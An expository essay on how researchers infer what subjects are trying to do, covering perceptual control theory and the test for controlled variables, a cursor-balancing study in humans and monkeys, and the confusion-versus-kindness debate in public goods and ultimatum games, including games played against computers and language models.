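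Suppose a subject keeps the marker within 1 mm of a point 30 mm above the mark. The subject's control is excellent, even though the mean error of about 30 mm makes the tracking look very poor.

### Pushing back

Powers starts with two equations that don't assume any goal:

$$q_o=f(q_i),\qquad q_i=g(q_o)+h(q_d)$$

Here $q_i$ is the input, which the subject senses, such as the marker's position. The output $q_o$ is what the subject does, such as moving a handle, and $q_d$ is an outside disturbance. The function $f$ describes the subject, while $g$ and $h$ describe how the handle and the disturbance move the marker. The subject's actions affect the same input that prompts them, so Powers solves the two equations together.

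Call the value of the input when nothing disturbs it $q_i^*$. Let $U$ be how much the output changes for each unit of change in the input, and $V$ how much the input changes for each unit of output. Then

$$q_i-q_i^*=\frac{h(q_d)}{1-UV}$$

If the subject does nothing, $UV$ is zero and the disturbance has its full effect. If the subject's actions oppose the disturbance, $UV$ is negative. Powers estimated that its magnitude was at least 30 for most practised subjects, so a disturbance that would have moved the marker 31 mm moved it at most 1 mm. A quantity that a subject protects in this way is a controlled variable, and $q_i^*$ is its preferred value.

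The same algebra applies to animals, which can't be told what to want. Suppose a rat wants 2 pellets of food a minute and has to press a lever 10 times for each. It should press 20 times a minute. If the experimenter adds half a free pellet a minute, it should slow to 15 presses, and at 2 free pellets it should stop. Powers cites an observation that animals do stop at about that point. But a rat that weighs food against effort would also work less when given free food. A better test is to require more presses per pellet. A rat that controls its food supply should press proportionally more, while one that weighs food against effort should settle for less food.

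Powers tested the equations on people who used a handle to control a marker on a screen while a computer added a slow, random, invisible disturbance to the marker's position. Subjects asked to keep the marker level with the centre held it there to within about 2% of the screen's full range. They did equally well when he asked them to hold it in "some other position". He measured the preferred position at the start of every run, before the disturbance began, because subjects didn't always choose the one he had in mind.

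Powers also asked subjects to move the marker in a slow rhythm. Before the disturbance started, the handle moved in the same rhythm as the marker. Once it started, the marker kept its rhythm but the handle moved irregularly, so an observer who watched only the handle would have missed what the subject was doing. Powers judged the rhythm by eye, which he admitted wasn't good enough for serious work.

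In another demonstration, he changed the computer so that the handle had a stronger effect near the edges of the screen than at the centre. Most subjects didn't notice, but the relation between the disturbance and their handle movements changed from a straight line to a curve. The curve was the inverse of $g$, so it described the equipment. Psychologists who vary a stimulus and plot the response can mistake such a curve for a property of the subject, an error Powers calls a behavioural illusion. For example, if each centimetre of handle movement has half the effect, a subject has to move the handle twice as far to cancel the same disturbance, and may seem twice as motivated.

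Correlations can mislead in the same way. In absolute value, the handle's movements typically had a correlation above 0.99 with the disturbance, which the subjects couldn't see, and below 0.1 with the marker, which they could. Researchers looking for the best predictor of the response would therefore discard the marker, even though the subjects were controlling it.

### Four markers and one handle

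Powers showed subjects four markers side by side to find out which of several quantities a subject is controlling. The subject's handle moved all four markers, two in one direction and two in the other, and each marker had its own random disturbance. Each subject picked one marker and held it steady.

For each marker, the experimenter calculates how much it would vary if the handle and the disturbance had nothing to do with each other, and compares this with how much it did vary. Powers's measure of stability is

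$$S=1-\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{exp}}}{V_{\text{obs}}}}$$

where $V_{\text{exp}}$ is the expected variance and $V_{\text{obs}}$ the observed variance. Suppose the handle and the disturbance would each give a marker a variance of 100. If they are unrelated, the variances add up to 200. If the observed variance is only 8, then

$$S=1-\sqrt{\frac{200}{8}}=1-5=-4$$

For the variance to fall from 200 to 8, the handle's effect must have a correlation of −0.96 with the disturbance. An $S$ of zero means the subject isn't controlling the marker, and a positive $S$ means the subject's actions make it less stable.

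The markers subjects had chosen typically scored between −4 and −9. Other markers could score as low as −1 in short runs, because a slow disturbance changes direction only a few times a minute and can oppose the handle by chance. Over ten minutes, the other markers' scores came close to zero.

A low $S$ isn't quite enough to show that the subject is controlling a quantity, because the subject also has to sense it to control it. Powers checked this by covering the chosen marker with a strip of cardboard, and the subject lost control of it. Covering the other markers made no difference.

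### Reading minds with a joystick

Richard Marken, a psychologist who took up Powers's theory, used the test to track changes in subjects' goals. In a 1983 experiment, whose report is reprinted in Marken (2001), *More Mind Readings*, subjects used a joystick that moved both a square and a diamond, and tried to move one of them back and forth. Each shape had its own disturbance, and a tone signaled when to switch shapes. An observer could not tell from the shapes' movements which one a subject was moving on purpose.

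Marken used the plain ratio of expected to observed variance, which would be 25 in the worked example. He calculated it only for the square, and took a ratio above 1.2 to mean that the subject was controlling the square. One subject's ratios were between 1.62 and 2.01 just before the end of the periods for controlling the square, and between 0.73 and 1.14 just before the end of those for the diamond. The other subject's were 1.20 to 1.43 and 0.86 to 1.13. When a subject moved the joystick without looking at the screen, six of the seven readings were at or below 1.10, but the last was 1.26. That isn't very surprising, since each reading had a 5% chance of passing 1.2 by luck.

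Marken's ratios are much lower than 25 partly because his subjects were moving the shapes, and deliberate movement counts as observed variance. Suppose a subject sweeps the square back and forth with a variance of 100 and perfectly cancels a disturbance with a variance of 10. The joystick then has a variance of 110, the expected variance is 120 and the ratio is 1.2. If the disturbance also had a variance of 100, the same perfect control would give a ratio of 3. The test therefore works best when disturbances are large compared with the subject's deliberate movements.

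A later program, described in Marken's *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, avoids part of this problem. It is a game in which three characters move around a screen and the player uses the mouse to make one of them dodge, or eat, a stream of doughnuts. The mouse moves all three, and each has a different disturbance. The computer calculates the correlation between each character's movements and its own disturbance, and picks the character with the lowest correlation. That character then turns into someone else, and the player can switch to another.

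If the player controls a character perfectly, its movements have no correlation with its disturbance, however large the player's deliberate movements are. The other two characters are still moved by their own disturbances, as well as by the mouse movements that cancel the first character's disturbance. If the deliberate movement and all the disturbances have equal variance, the correlation between each of these two characters' movements and its own disturbance is about 0.58. But if the program only picks the character with the lowest correlation, it will always pick one, even when the player isn't controlling any of them. To detect that case, the program would also have to check that the lowest correlation is below some threshold.

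### Candidates that pass together

The computer in this game has only three candidates to consider, but experimenters usually aren't given a list. Powers counted 16 things a subject could hold constant even with just four markers and one handle. These included the position of each marker, the difference in height between two markers, three markers lying in a straight line, and the angle that three markers form. Many of his subjects didn't see these possibilities until he gave them broad hints, and an experimenter could easily miss them too. *Control of Perception*, an online demonstration, makes the same point with a rectangle whose area, shape or tilt a person can control.

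Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, describes how to test a guess about which variable a subject is controlling. The researcher applies something that should disturb the variable and rejects the guess if the disturbance has its full effect. If the subject cancels the disturbance, the researcher tries others and tentatively accepts the guess once the subject has cancelled them all. For example, beavers may build dams to silence the sound of running water. A researcher could test this by playing the sound through a loudspeaker, and a beaver that piled material around the speaker until it was quiet would support the guess. Marken notes that nobody had done the test systematically.

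If two quantities vary together, both will usually pass the test for control. Suppose a subject controls a marker's position, which has an expected variance of 200 and an observed variance of 8. The experimenter instead guesses that the subject controls the marker's position plus something unrelated with a variance of 12. This quantity has an expected variance of 212 and an observed variance of 20, so $S$ is about −2.3. That looks like control, though weaker than the right guess would show. Comparing candidates helps, but disturbing the part in which they differ is a better test. According to Marken, researchers who studied how people catch fly balls had several candidates, including the ball's apparent path, speed and acceleration as the catcher sees them, but had not yet done the tests that would distinguish them.

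An experimenter can also be wrong to reject a guess about the goal. A subject may want to keep a marker still but be too slow to cancel a fast disturbance. Some goals are constraints, like keeping a cursor on the screen. A subject with that goal may ignore small disturbances and respond only near the edge, so a test that uses only small disturbances would wrongly suggest that the subject doesn't care where the cursor is.

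Finding a controlled variable also doesn't explain why the subject controls it. A person may hold a marker on the centre for money, out of pride or to please the experimenter, and will cancel the same disturbances in each case. The experimenter could only tell these aims apart by changing the pay or the instructions.

### A knot over a dot

In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) tested how well people infer a goal by watching someone whose goal the researchers already knew. They filmed two people, each holding a pen in one loop of a rubber band knotted in the middle. One moved a pen around on a whiteboard. The other was told to keep the knot over a dot, and so had to move in the opposite direction, leaving a trail of ink.

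None of the 102 visitors to university open days who watched the film worked out the instruction. Many thought the person was drawing something, such as two kangaroos boxing. In an online version that mentioned the knot, 26 of the 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before got it right. Telling people where to look made little difference. Five of the 40 people told to watch the knot succeeded, as did four of the 39 told to watch the pen. However, those told to watch the knot rated the time they spent doing so at only 4.8 out of 10, so this wasn't a very strong test of attention.

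The researchers then built a model that did nothing but keep the knot near a chosen point. It reproduced the pen's movements to within 7% of their range when that point was the dot, and to within 3% when the point could be slightly to one side. Willett and colleagues attribute the offset to the person's viewing angle, which made the knot look as if it was over the dot when it wasn't. An experimenter measuring from the film would have recorded an error, although the person was probably following the instructions exactly, as far as they could see.

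The good fit doesn't rule out every other goal, since someone who tried to mirror the other pen, with the dot as the centre, would have made the same movements. Willett and colleagues call the mirroring a side effect, and they can be fairly confident of this because they gave the instruction. Without it, they would have needed a disturbance for which the two goals require different movements. For example, if one person's half of the rubber band were twice as stiff, the other person would have to move roughly twice as far to keep the knot still, while someone who was mirroring would move the same distance as before.

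### Keep it central, or keep it still

Giving subjects different instructions and then trying to recover those instructions from their performance is a more demanding test of a method. Researchers apply the same idea to trained AI models when they plant an objective and look for it. Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024) used this kind of test in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, with the unstable cursor that subjects had to keep on the screen for six seconds. They wanted to learn what monkeys were trying to do in the task so that researchers could later look for those aims in recordings of the monkeys' brains.

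Eighteen students took part. Besides the six who had to keep the cursor central and the six who had to keep it still, there were six whom the researchers told only to avoid failing. They also had data from two rhesus monkeys that had learned the task in an earlier study. The cursor obeyed a simple equation:

$$\dot x=\lambda(x+p)$$

where $x$ is the cursor's position, $\dot x$ its velocity, $p$ the position of the hand and $\lambda$ the difficulty. If the cursor is 5 cm to the right of the centre, a hand 5 cm to the left stops it there. To bring the cursor back, the hand has to go further, perhaps to 6 cm, and then the cursor moves left at $\lambda$ centimetres a second. People who want the cursor central should therefore make larger hand movements relative to the cursor than people who only want it still.

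The students came on three consecutive days. The task became harder in steps, each lasting until a student had succeeded 10 times or tried 20 times, and ended when the student succeeded in fewer than one trial in ten. The two instructed groups succeeded about equally often, but their hand movements differed clearly, even with only 12 people. The centring group's longer lag would arise by chance in about one in 250 experiments, and its larger ratio of hand to cursor movement in fewer than one in 1,000.

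The researchers had predicted both differences with a computer model of a person who sees and moves imperfectly, reacts after 50 milliseconds and dislikes effort. One version of the model heavily penalised the cursor's distance from the centre, and the other heavily penalised its speed. Neither version behaved like the other when the researchers changed the penalty on effort a hundredfold, varied the delay between 30 and 70 milliseconds, or changed the random variability in movement by 10% either way. The 10% range is narrow, though, given how much this variability differs between people.

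### Labels for single trials

Someone may try to centre the cursor in one trial and only to keep it still in the next, so the researchers also wanted to label each trial. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to distinguish two kinds of example, on 2,250 simulated trials for each goal. It used only the cursor's typical distance from the centre and its typical speed in each trial. It labelled a trial as centring if it estimated the probability of centring at 95% or more, as keeping still if the estimate was below 5%, and as uncertain otherwise.

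On new simulated trials, the classifier mistook 6.2% of centring trials for keeping still and 5.5% of keeping-still trials for centring. At these error rates, its labels for the rarer aim would be less reliable if a subject nearly always did the same thing. Suppose a monkey tried to keep the cursor still in 900 trials and to centre it in 100. The classifier would wrongly label about 50 of the 900 as centring and correctly label about 94 of the 100, so about a third of the trials labelled as centring would be keeping-still trials. Anyone who sorted brain recordings by these labels would mix the two aims.

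When its probabilities were averaged over each person's trials, the classifier favored the right instruction for all 12 instructed students, which would happen about once in 4,000 times by guessing. It was trained without human data, although the researchers had adjusted the model's cost function so that the model succeeded about as often as people did. The classifier was less reliable on single trials, many of which fell into the uncertain range. One of the reviewers, whose comments eLife published with the paper, noted that it put some instructed people's trials in the wrong category almost as often as in the right one.

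Sadeghi and colleagues then applied the classifier to the students who had been told only not to fail, and to the monkeys. One monkey seemed to prefer keeping the cursor still, and the other centring it. Some of the students also showed a clear preference for one of these goals.

### Subjects without instructions

The reviewers were less convinced by these last results. One objected that the data hadn't revealed two objectives, because the researchers had chosen both in advance to simplify the problem. This reviewer also saw no real evidence that subjects switched between the two objectives from trial to trial. If they had, most trials should have looked like one or the other, and possibly more than a third fell in between. Sadeghi and colleagues agreed that switching was hard to establish and suggested that subjects might sometimes combine the two objectives. They had deliberately studied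 the extremes first and thought the clear cases would still be useful for sorting brain recordings.

Another reviewer suggested that subjects might control the cursor in a single way that looked different from trial to trial because of random variability and the cursor's instability. In the reviewer's simulations, a simple controller produced both patterns when its gain changed slightly. The researchers replied that changing the costs in their model also changes its gains, so the two descriptions may not conflict. They acknowledged that chance sometimes produced both patterns in their simulations too, but said it didn't produce the consistent differences between the instructed groups. They don't claim that their model is the true one.

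This reply is persuasive for the instructed groups, because the instructions were the only planned difference between them. It is weaker for the uninstructed subjects, whose goal may not have been among the classifier's options. A reviewer pointed out that the real task carries no penalty while the cursor is on the screen and a large one once it leaves. Sadeghi and colleagues found this interesting but difficult to build into their kind of model. Someone with that goal might pull the cursor back when it drifted towards the edge and leave it alone near the middle, and could produce many of the trials in between without switching aims. The classifier can mark such a trial as uncertain, but it can't show that the subject had a different goal.

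Another suggestion was to train the classifier on all but one of the instructed students, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each student. The researchers preferred to train on simulations because the human data were limited and noisy, and because they wanted a method that would work without instructed subjects. That aim is reasonable for research on monkeys, but the suggested check would have shown how much accuracy the classifier lost because real people don't behave quite like the model.

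Two reviewers also asked for disturbances. The researchers simulated trials in which the cursor began slightly to the left or right of the centre, and the two objectives became easier to distinguish. If the cursor jumps 2 cm to the right, a subject who wants to keep it still should move the hand 2 cm to the left to hold the cursor at its new position, while one who wants it central should move the hand further to bring it back. The researchers left the experiment itself for future work. It would be more informative with jumps of several sizes, because a subject who cares only about keeping the cursor on the screen might leave it where it was after a jump of 2 cm but bring it back after one of 8 cm.

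## Games between people, and the same games against a computer

In a tracking task, nobody else gains or loses from what the subject does. A game with two or more players adds another possible aim, because a player can care about what the others get. Smith kept payoffs private to prevent this, but in many games the players know exactly how their choices affect each other's payoffs.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

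| The other player | Own choice | Own points | Lead over the other | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Defect | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defects | Cooperate | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Defects | Defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Defecting raises both a player's own points and their lead, whatever the other player does, so an experimenter who sees someone defect can't tell whether that person wants points or wants to win. Cooperating raises the joint total, but a selfish player might also cooperate in the hope that the other will cooperate in the next round.

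### Decomposed games

In *Motivational Bases of Choice in Experimental Games* (1968), David Messick and Charles McClintock separated these aims with decomposed games. Each option in a decomposed game fixes how many points the player and the other person get, so the player doesn't have to guess what the other will do. Some prisoner's dilemmas can be decomposed this way. If the top payoff above were 4 instead of 5, cooperating would mean giving the other player 3 points, and defecting would mean taking 1 point for oneself.

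The experimenter can then choose options that pull the aims apart:

| Option (own points, other's points) | Own gain | Joint gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 6 | **12** | 0 |
| (7, 3) | **7** | 10 | 4 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | **5** |

A player who wants the largest total should take the first option, and one who wants the most points for themselves should take the second. Only a player who wants to be as far ahead as possible should take the third, which means giving up 2 points.

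Messick and McClintock's games offered two options at a time, so they needed several kinds of game to distinguish three aims. Their theory also allowed a player's aim to vary from one choice to the next, with a certain probability for each aim. For example, a player who picks (6, 6) over (7, 3) in the table in 30% of choices would be pursuing joint gain 30% of the time. If the same player picks (5, 0) over (7, 3) in 20% of choices, relative gain accounts for 20%, which leaves 50% for own gain. The remaining pair can be used to check these figures. Only relative gain favours (5, 0) over (6, 6), so the player should pick (5, 0) in 20% of those choices too. Messick and McClintock found that own gain alone could not explain their players' choices.

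An aim can also be a matter of degree. Griesinger and Livingston (1973), in *Toward a model of interpersonal motivation in experimental games*, described a player by the relative weights they put on their own and the other's outcomes. If a player values each of their own points at 1 and each of the other's at $w$, the three options are worth

$$6+6w,\qquad 7+3w,\qquad 5$$

A joint-gain player has a $w$ of 1, an own-gain player 0 and a relative-gain player −1. But the first option, (6, 6), is best for anyone with a $w$ above 1/3, and the third is best for anyone with a $w$ below −2/3. So a player who takes (6, 6) may care less about the other person than about themselves. They may also want equality rather than the largest total, because (6, 6) is the only equal split. Offering a choice between (6, 6) and (5, 9) would distinguish these two motives.

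MacCrimmon and Messick (1976), in *A framework for social motives*, say that a person shows a social motive when they consider others' outcomes when making choices. All these calculations assume that the player understands the outcomes, which turned out to be doubtful in more complicated games.

### Paying people by rank

A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, gave each of five players 60 tokens a round. A player earned one cent for each token they kept, while each token they put into a common fund paid all five players half a cent. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver half a cent and earned the group two and a half cents in total. If everybody gave everything, each would earn $1.50 a round instead of the 60 cents they would earn if everybody kept everything, but a player who wanted only money should give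 nothing.

People usually give about half their tokens at first and less in later rounds. Economists often attribute the giving to kindness, but Andreoni pointed out that the design makes mistakes look like kindness, because the selfish choice is to give nothing and a confused player can only err by giving too much.

To measure the confusion, Andreoni removed the reasons for kindness. Players in his Rank condition played the same game, but were paid according to how their earnings ranked in their group of five, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Giving nothing was still the best way to make money, but total pay was fixed, so nobody could make the group richer by giving. Telling people their rank might change their behaviour even if it didn't affect their pay, so players in a third condition saw their rank but received their ordinary earnings. Each condition had 40 students,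 whom he reshuffled into new groups every round so that nobody could build a reputation.

| Condition | Tokens given, round 1 | Tokens given, round 10 | Tokens given, all rounds | Choices to give nothing, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 56% | 27% | 44% | 28% |
| Rank shown, ordinary pay | 46% | 9% | 23% | 43% |
| Rank shown, pay by rank | 33% | 5% | 13% | 75% |

Andreoni counted people who still gave when paid by rank as confused, and the additional people who gave in the middle condition as kind. The remaining difference between the middle condition and the ordinary game could be due to either confusion or kindness. By this method, confusion accounts for 33% to 57% of cooperation, and kindness for the rest.

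Those percentages count people who gave anything at all. If we count the tokens given in the ordinary game instead, about 28% would be due to confusion and 23% to kindness. Nearly half would remain unclassified, because showing people their rank halved the amount they gave. Seeing their rank may have cleared up their confusion, or it may have made them care about coming first.

One student who gave under rank pay had worked out the best strategy and followed it for five rounds, then gave everything away to "give others a chance". Andreoni's method wrongly counts this student as confused. The method probably also overstates confusion a little because paying by rank makes the rules harder to follow.

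### Groupmates who can't spend the money

Replacing the other players with computers is a simpler way to remove the reasons for kindness. If people still contribute when no person benefits, generosity can't be the whole reason they contribute.

*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) compared 20 people who played in groups of four with 32 people who each played with three computers. Houser and Kurzban told the second group that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance, and showed them the total before every decision. People gave 52.8% of their tokens in human groups and 28.6% in computer groups. The researchers divided the second figure by the first and attributed 54% of the giving to confusion.

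They also disagreed with Andreoni about why giving declines over time. He thought that confusion faded in the first few rounds and that kind players then gave up because others didn't reciprocate. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, giving fell from 46% to 14% with computers but only from 62% to 51% with people. The gap, their measure of social motives, grew from 16 percentage points to 37, and they concluded that fading confusion could explain the whole decline. However, there were only five human groups, and each stayed together for all ten rounds. A selfish player therefore had a reason to give early on, to encourage the others, so strategy rather than kindness may explain some of the gap. Selfish players had no such reason in the last round, when people still gave half their tokens.

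Researchers running public-goods experiments often ask players how much they would give for each possible average contribution by their groupmates. Roughly 60% are conditional cooperators, who give more when the others give more. Many economists had taken this as evidence of fairness, because someone who dislikes unequal outcomes would do the same. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) put people in groups with computers. About half still gave more when the computers gave more, and the mix of types was statistically indistinguishable from the usual one. People who misunderstood how to maximise their income also gave more. If the computer is a fair control, confusion could account for nearly all the conditional cooperation in such experiments. In the University of Oxford's 2016 account of the work, *New experiments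 challenge economic game assumptions*, Burton-Chellew said many of these players seemed to think that generosity would make them money.

That experiment was fairly small, and it compared its players with those in other researchers' studies. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a replication in which 845 people answered the same questions twice, once for human groupmates and once for computer ones. Before the computer version, they had to click a button confirming they understood they were "in a group with the computer only". They gave 34% of their money to groups of people and 30% to groups of computers. The share of players who were conditional cooperators was 76% with people and 69% with computers. Most of those who answered the computer version first also gave more when the computers gave more, so they weren't just repeating their answers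 about people.

Players who care about fairness and aren't confused should cooperate conditionally with people and give nothing to computers, but only 7% of the players did both. The test is strict, since a player who gives generously to people and a single coin to computers also fails it. The average amounts given to people and to computers are a better measure, but even these differ by only about a tenth.

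These estimates of confusion seem to conflict, but they are closer if one compares people who have had the same amount of practice:

| Experiment | All rounds | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni (people who gave) | 33–57% | 81% | 14–50% |
| Houser and Kurzban (tokens) | 54% | 74% | 27% |
| *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (money) | | 89% (single decision) | |

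Confusion seems to explain most of what people give the first time they play, but much less after ten rounds. An experimenter who infers motives from a single decision is therefore relying on the one most affected by confusion.

### Testing whether players understand

If people give because they are confused, teaching them the rules should make them give less. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, ran a modified version of the 2016 experiment in which people could play only after answering every quiz question correctly. Afterwards, at most 4% failed a question about how much to give to maximise their own benefit when the rest of the group gives 30 units. Wang and colleagues concluded that people contribute in games with other people because of social preferences, and suggested that social norms may be the main reason they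 also give to computers.

Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, objected that 74% of the players in one of Wang and colleagues' studies, after passing the quiz, failed a different question about whether the amount a player should give to earn the most in a round depends on what the others give. The right answer is no. A player who knows that giving zero is best when the others give 30 could still think that some other amount is best when they give 60. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some players may also believe their own gift can influence what the others give in the same round. They cite a much larger study of 2,042 people, in which about 40% failed a question like Wang and colleagues' after passing a quiz.

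Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer questions, so they couldn't show that the quiz had reduced confusion. In their *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues argued that researchers should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for designing an experiment, but it doesn't help researchers interpret the many experiments in which people were confused.

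*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports an experiment that better supports those who doubt that confusion explains giving. The experimenters told some players explicitly which strategies maximise their own income and which maximise the group's. This had no significant effect on how much they gave. If most givers had simply been trying to make money, many should have stopped once they knew how. But the players also learned how to make the group richer, which might have led some to give more while others gave less.

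Longer explanations don't necessarily help either. In the online experiment in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, 43% of people who read short instructions could say both what was best for them and what was best for the group, compared with 32% of those who read long instructions with numerical examples.

The wording of the instructions can also suggest a motive. Andreoni's instructions described gifts to the fund as investments and said that people who made "good investment decisions" might earn a considerable amount. A student who put money into the fund may have been trying to follow this advice. Fosgaard and Wengström cite an experiment in which people gave less to computer groups when the instructions described the gifts as donations.

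Another way to detect mistakes is to change the game so that giving everything is best for both the giver and the group. Players in such games often still hold something back. This looks like confusion, since neither a selfish player nor a generous one has a reason to do it, but it could also come from wanting to stay ahead of the others. If a token is worth 1 cent when kept and pays 1.2 cents to everyone when given, the giver gains 0.2 cents and everyone else gains 1.2, so the giver falls a cent behind. The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem, and a few decomposed choices beforehand would help to identify players who want to stay ahead.

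### Rejecting money from a computer

In some games people treat computers quite differently than they treat other people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who wants only money should accept any positive offer, but many people turn down low ones.

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (2003), Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 participants while they responded to proposals for splitting $10. Some proposals supposedly came from people and others from a computer, but the researchers had fixed both sets in advance and made them identical. Participants rejected offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them.

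Confusion about the rules can't explain the difference, because a confused player would have no reason to reject more offers from people than from computers. But the difference doesn't show what the players wanted. Rejecting $2 when the proposer would keep $8 makes the outcomes equal, removes the proposer's lead and punishes the proposer, and it costs the player $2 whichever of these is the aim. Sanfey and colleagues found that unfair offers increased activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with emotions such as disgust. This suggests that players disliked the offers, but a player with any of these aims could feel disgust.

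In a variant called the impunity game, the proposer keeps their share even if the other player rejects the offer, so rejecting an unfair offer makes the outcomes less equal. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues found in 2009 that about 40% of people rejected unfair offers anyway. Perhaps they wanted to express their anger or keep their self-respect. If so, some rejections in the ordinary game may also have little to do with what the proposer earns.

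### Treating computers like people

A computer partner is a good control only if people know that nobody else benefits from what they give, and behave accordingly. Someone used to sharing fairly may do so out of habit when they read the word "groupmates" on a screen, even if they understand the payoffs perfectly, and the control would then overstate confusion. Suppose people give 10 coins to a human group and 6 to computers. The experimenter would attribute 60% of the giving to confusion, but if 2 of the 6 coins came from habit, the right figure would be 40%.

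*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* reports that people in an earlier study who said they had played with computers as if the computers were human also gave them more. That fits habit, but a confused player who thought it paid to match the group would match humans and computers alike. The paper also argues that habit doesn't justify the usual interpretation. People who give automatically to computers may also give automatically to strangers they will never meet again, and those gifts would not show a considered wish for fair outcomes. Disbelief doesn't justify that interpretation either, since people who doubt what the laboratory tells them may suspect that their supposedly human partners are computers.

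A single choice can't show whether someone gives out of habit or confusion, but the difference still matters. A person with a habit of fairness would probably be fair in many other situations, while a person who has misread the rules should stop giving once they notice what it costs them. Economists have also found conditional cooperators who match others' gifts only when doing so makes the group better off. A player who matched gifts because they thought it made them money would be unlikely to draw that distinction.

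Experimenters can look for learning by varying what players see between rounds. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, giving fell most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could also see what their groupmates had given. More than half the players said afterwards that they had wanted to make as much money as possible. Fair-minded players should have responded mainly to what their groupmates did, so the larger fall suggests that many players were learning that gifts cost them money.

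Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, describe a control that doesn't mention partners. Players decide how many virtual coins to put into a box that pays uncertain returns. They are playing a public goods game with one another but don't know it, so they can't be fair to anyone out of habit. The method can show how people behave when they are trying to work out what pays. Because it deliberately keeps every player ignorant, it can't show how many people in the ordinary game are doing the same.

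The control can also understate confusion. *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior* reports that people cooperated more with a human than with a computer in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In interviews, some said they had thought they could influence the human's choices but not the computer's, which they believed were random. The computer actually copied their previous move 80% of the time. Some of the extra cooperation with people may therefore have been an attempt to get more points out of them. Simply subtracting cooperation with the computer from cooperation with people would count that attempt as kindness.

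Players' beliefs about their partner matter even more when the partner is a language model. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes had people play a guessing game in which the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average guess. If everyone reasons perfectly, they all choose zero. People guessed lower against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose zero. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. An experimenter who used such a model as the computer partner in a public goods game would remove the human beneficiary but also change what players expect their partners to do. Using a program that gives random amounts, and telling players so, avoids most of this problem.

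## Shared tasks: two people, or a person and a machine

When two people carry a table or turn a crank together, there is often only one result for both of them, whereas in a public goods game the experimenter knows how much each player gave. One person's score already depends on skill, equipment and the choice of measure as well as on what the person wants. A joint score depends on all of these for both people, and also on how their actions combine.

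Suppose two people move the same handle towards a target 10 cm away. A spring resists them, so the handle moves 1 cm for every newton of net force, and it stops at 8 cm. This 2 cm error would be the same whether each person pushed with 4 newtons or one pushed with 10 while the other pulled back with 2. The one who pulled back may have wanted the handle somewhere else, or may have expected the partner to overshoot.

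Measuring each person's force separately helps, but the best force for one person depends on what the other is doing. Someone may push gently out of indifference, or because the partner is already pushing hard enough.

### Whose error and whose effort

*A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* (Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet, 2012) classifies joint action by the terms in each partner's cost function. In the simplified version below, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the partners' distances from their own targets, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the forces they use.

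| Behaviour | First partner minimises | Second partner minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activity | $e_1^2+u_1^2$ | $e_2^2+u_2^2$ |
| Collaboration | $e_1^2+e_2^2+u_1^2$ | $e_1^2+e_2^2+u_2^2$ |
| Competition | $e_1^2-e_2^2+u_1^2$ | $e_2^2-e_1^2+u_2^2$ |
| Cooperation (assistance) | $e_1^2+u_1^2$ | $e_1^2+u_1^2$ |
| Cooperation (teaching) | $e_1^2+u_1^2$ | $e_1^2+u_2^2$ |

Co-active partners each attend only to their own performance. Collaborators also want each other's errors to be small, while competitors want them to be large, so the two differ only in the sign given to the partner's error. Jarrassé and colleagues use "cooperation" more narrowly than most people do, to mean that the partners have unequal roles from the start. An assistant works entirely for the other person's accuracy and comfort. A teacher wants the student to succeed but also limits their own effort, which forces the student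 to do the work.

Jarrassé and colleagues derived these definitions from theory rather than from experiments, partly because few experiments were available. The definitions still help identify which experiments could distinguish the aims.

If both people want the handle in the same place, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are always equal. A collaborator then minimises $2e^2+u_1^2$, but so would a selfish partner who cared twice as much about accuracy, so even unlimited data from this task could not distinguish the two.

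Giving the partners different targets does separate them. Suppose the first person's target is at 0 cm and the second's is at 10 cm. Each chooses the best force given what the other is doing, and positive forces push the handle towards 10 cm.

| Each person cares about | Handle (cm) | First person's force (N) | Second person's force (N) | Sum of squared errors (cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own error | 3.3 | −3.3 | 6.7 | 56 |
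| Both errors | 4 | 2 | 2 | 52 |
| Own error minus the other's | 0 | −10 | 10 | 100 |

The joint score barely distinguishes the first two rows, but the forces do, because a first person who cares about both errors pushes the handle away from their own target.

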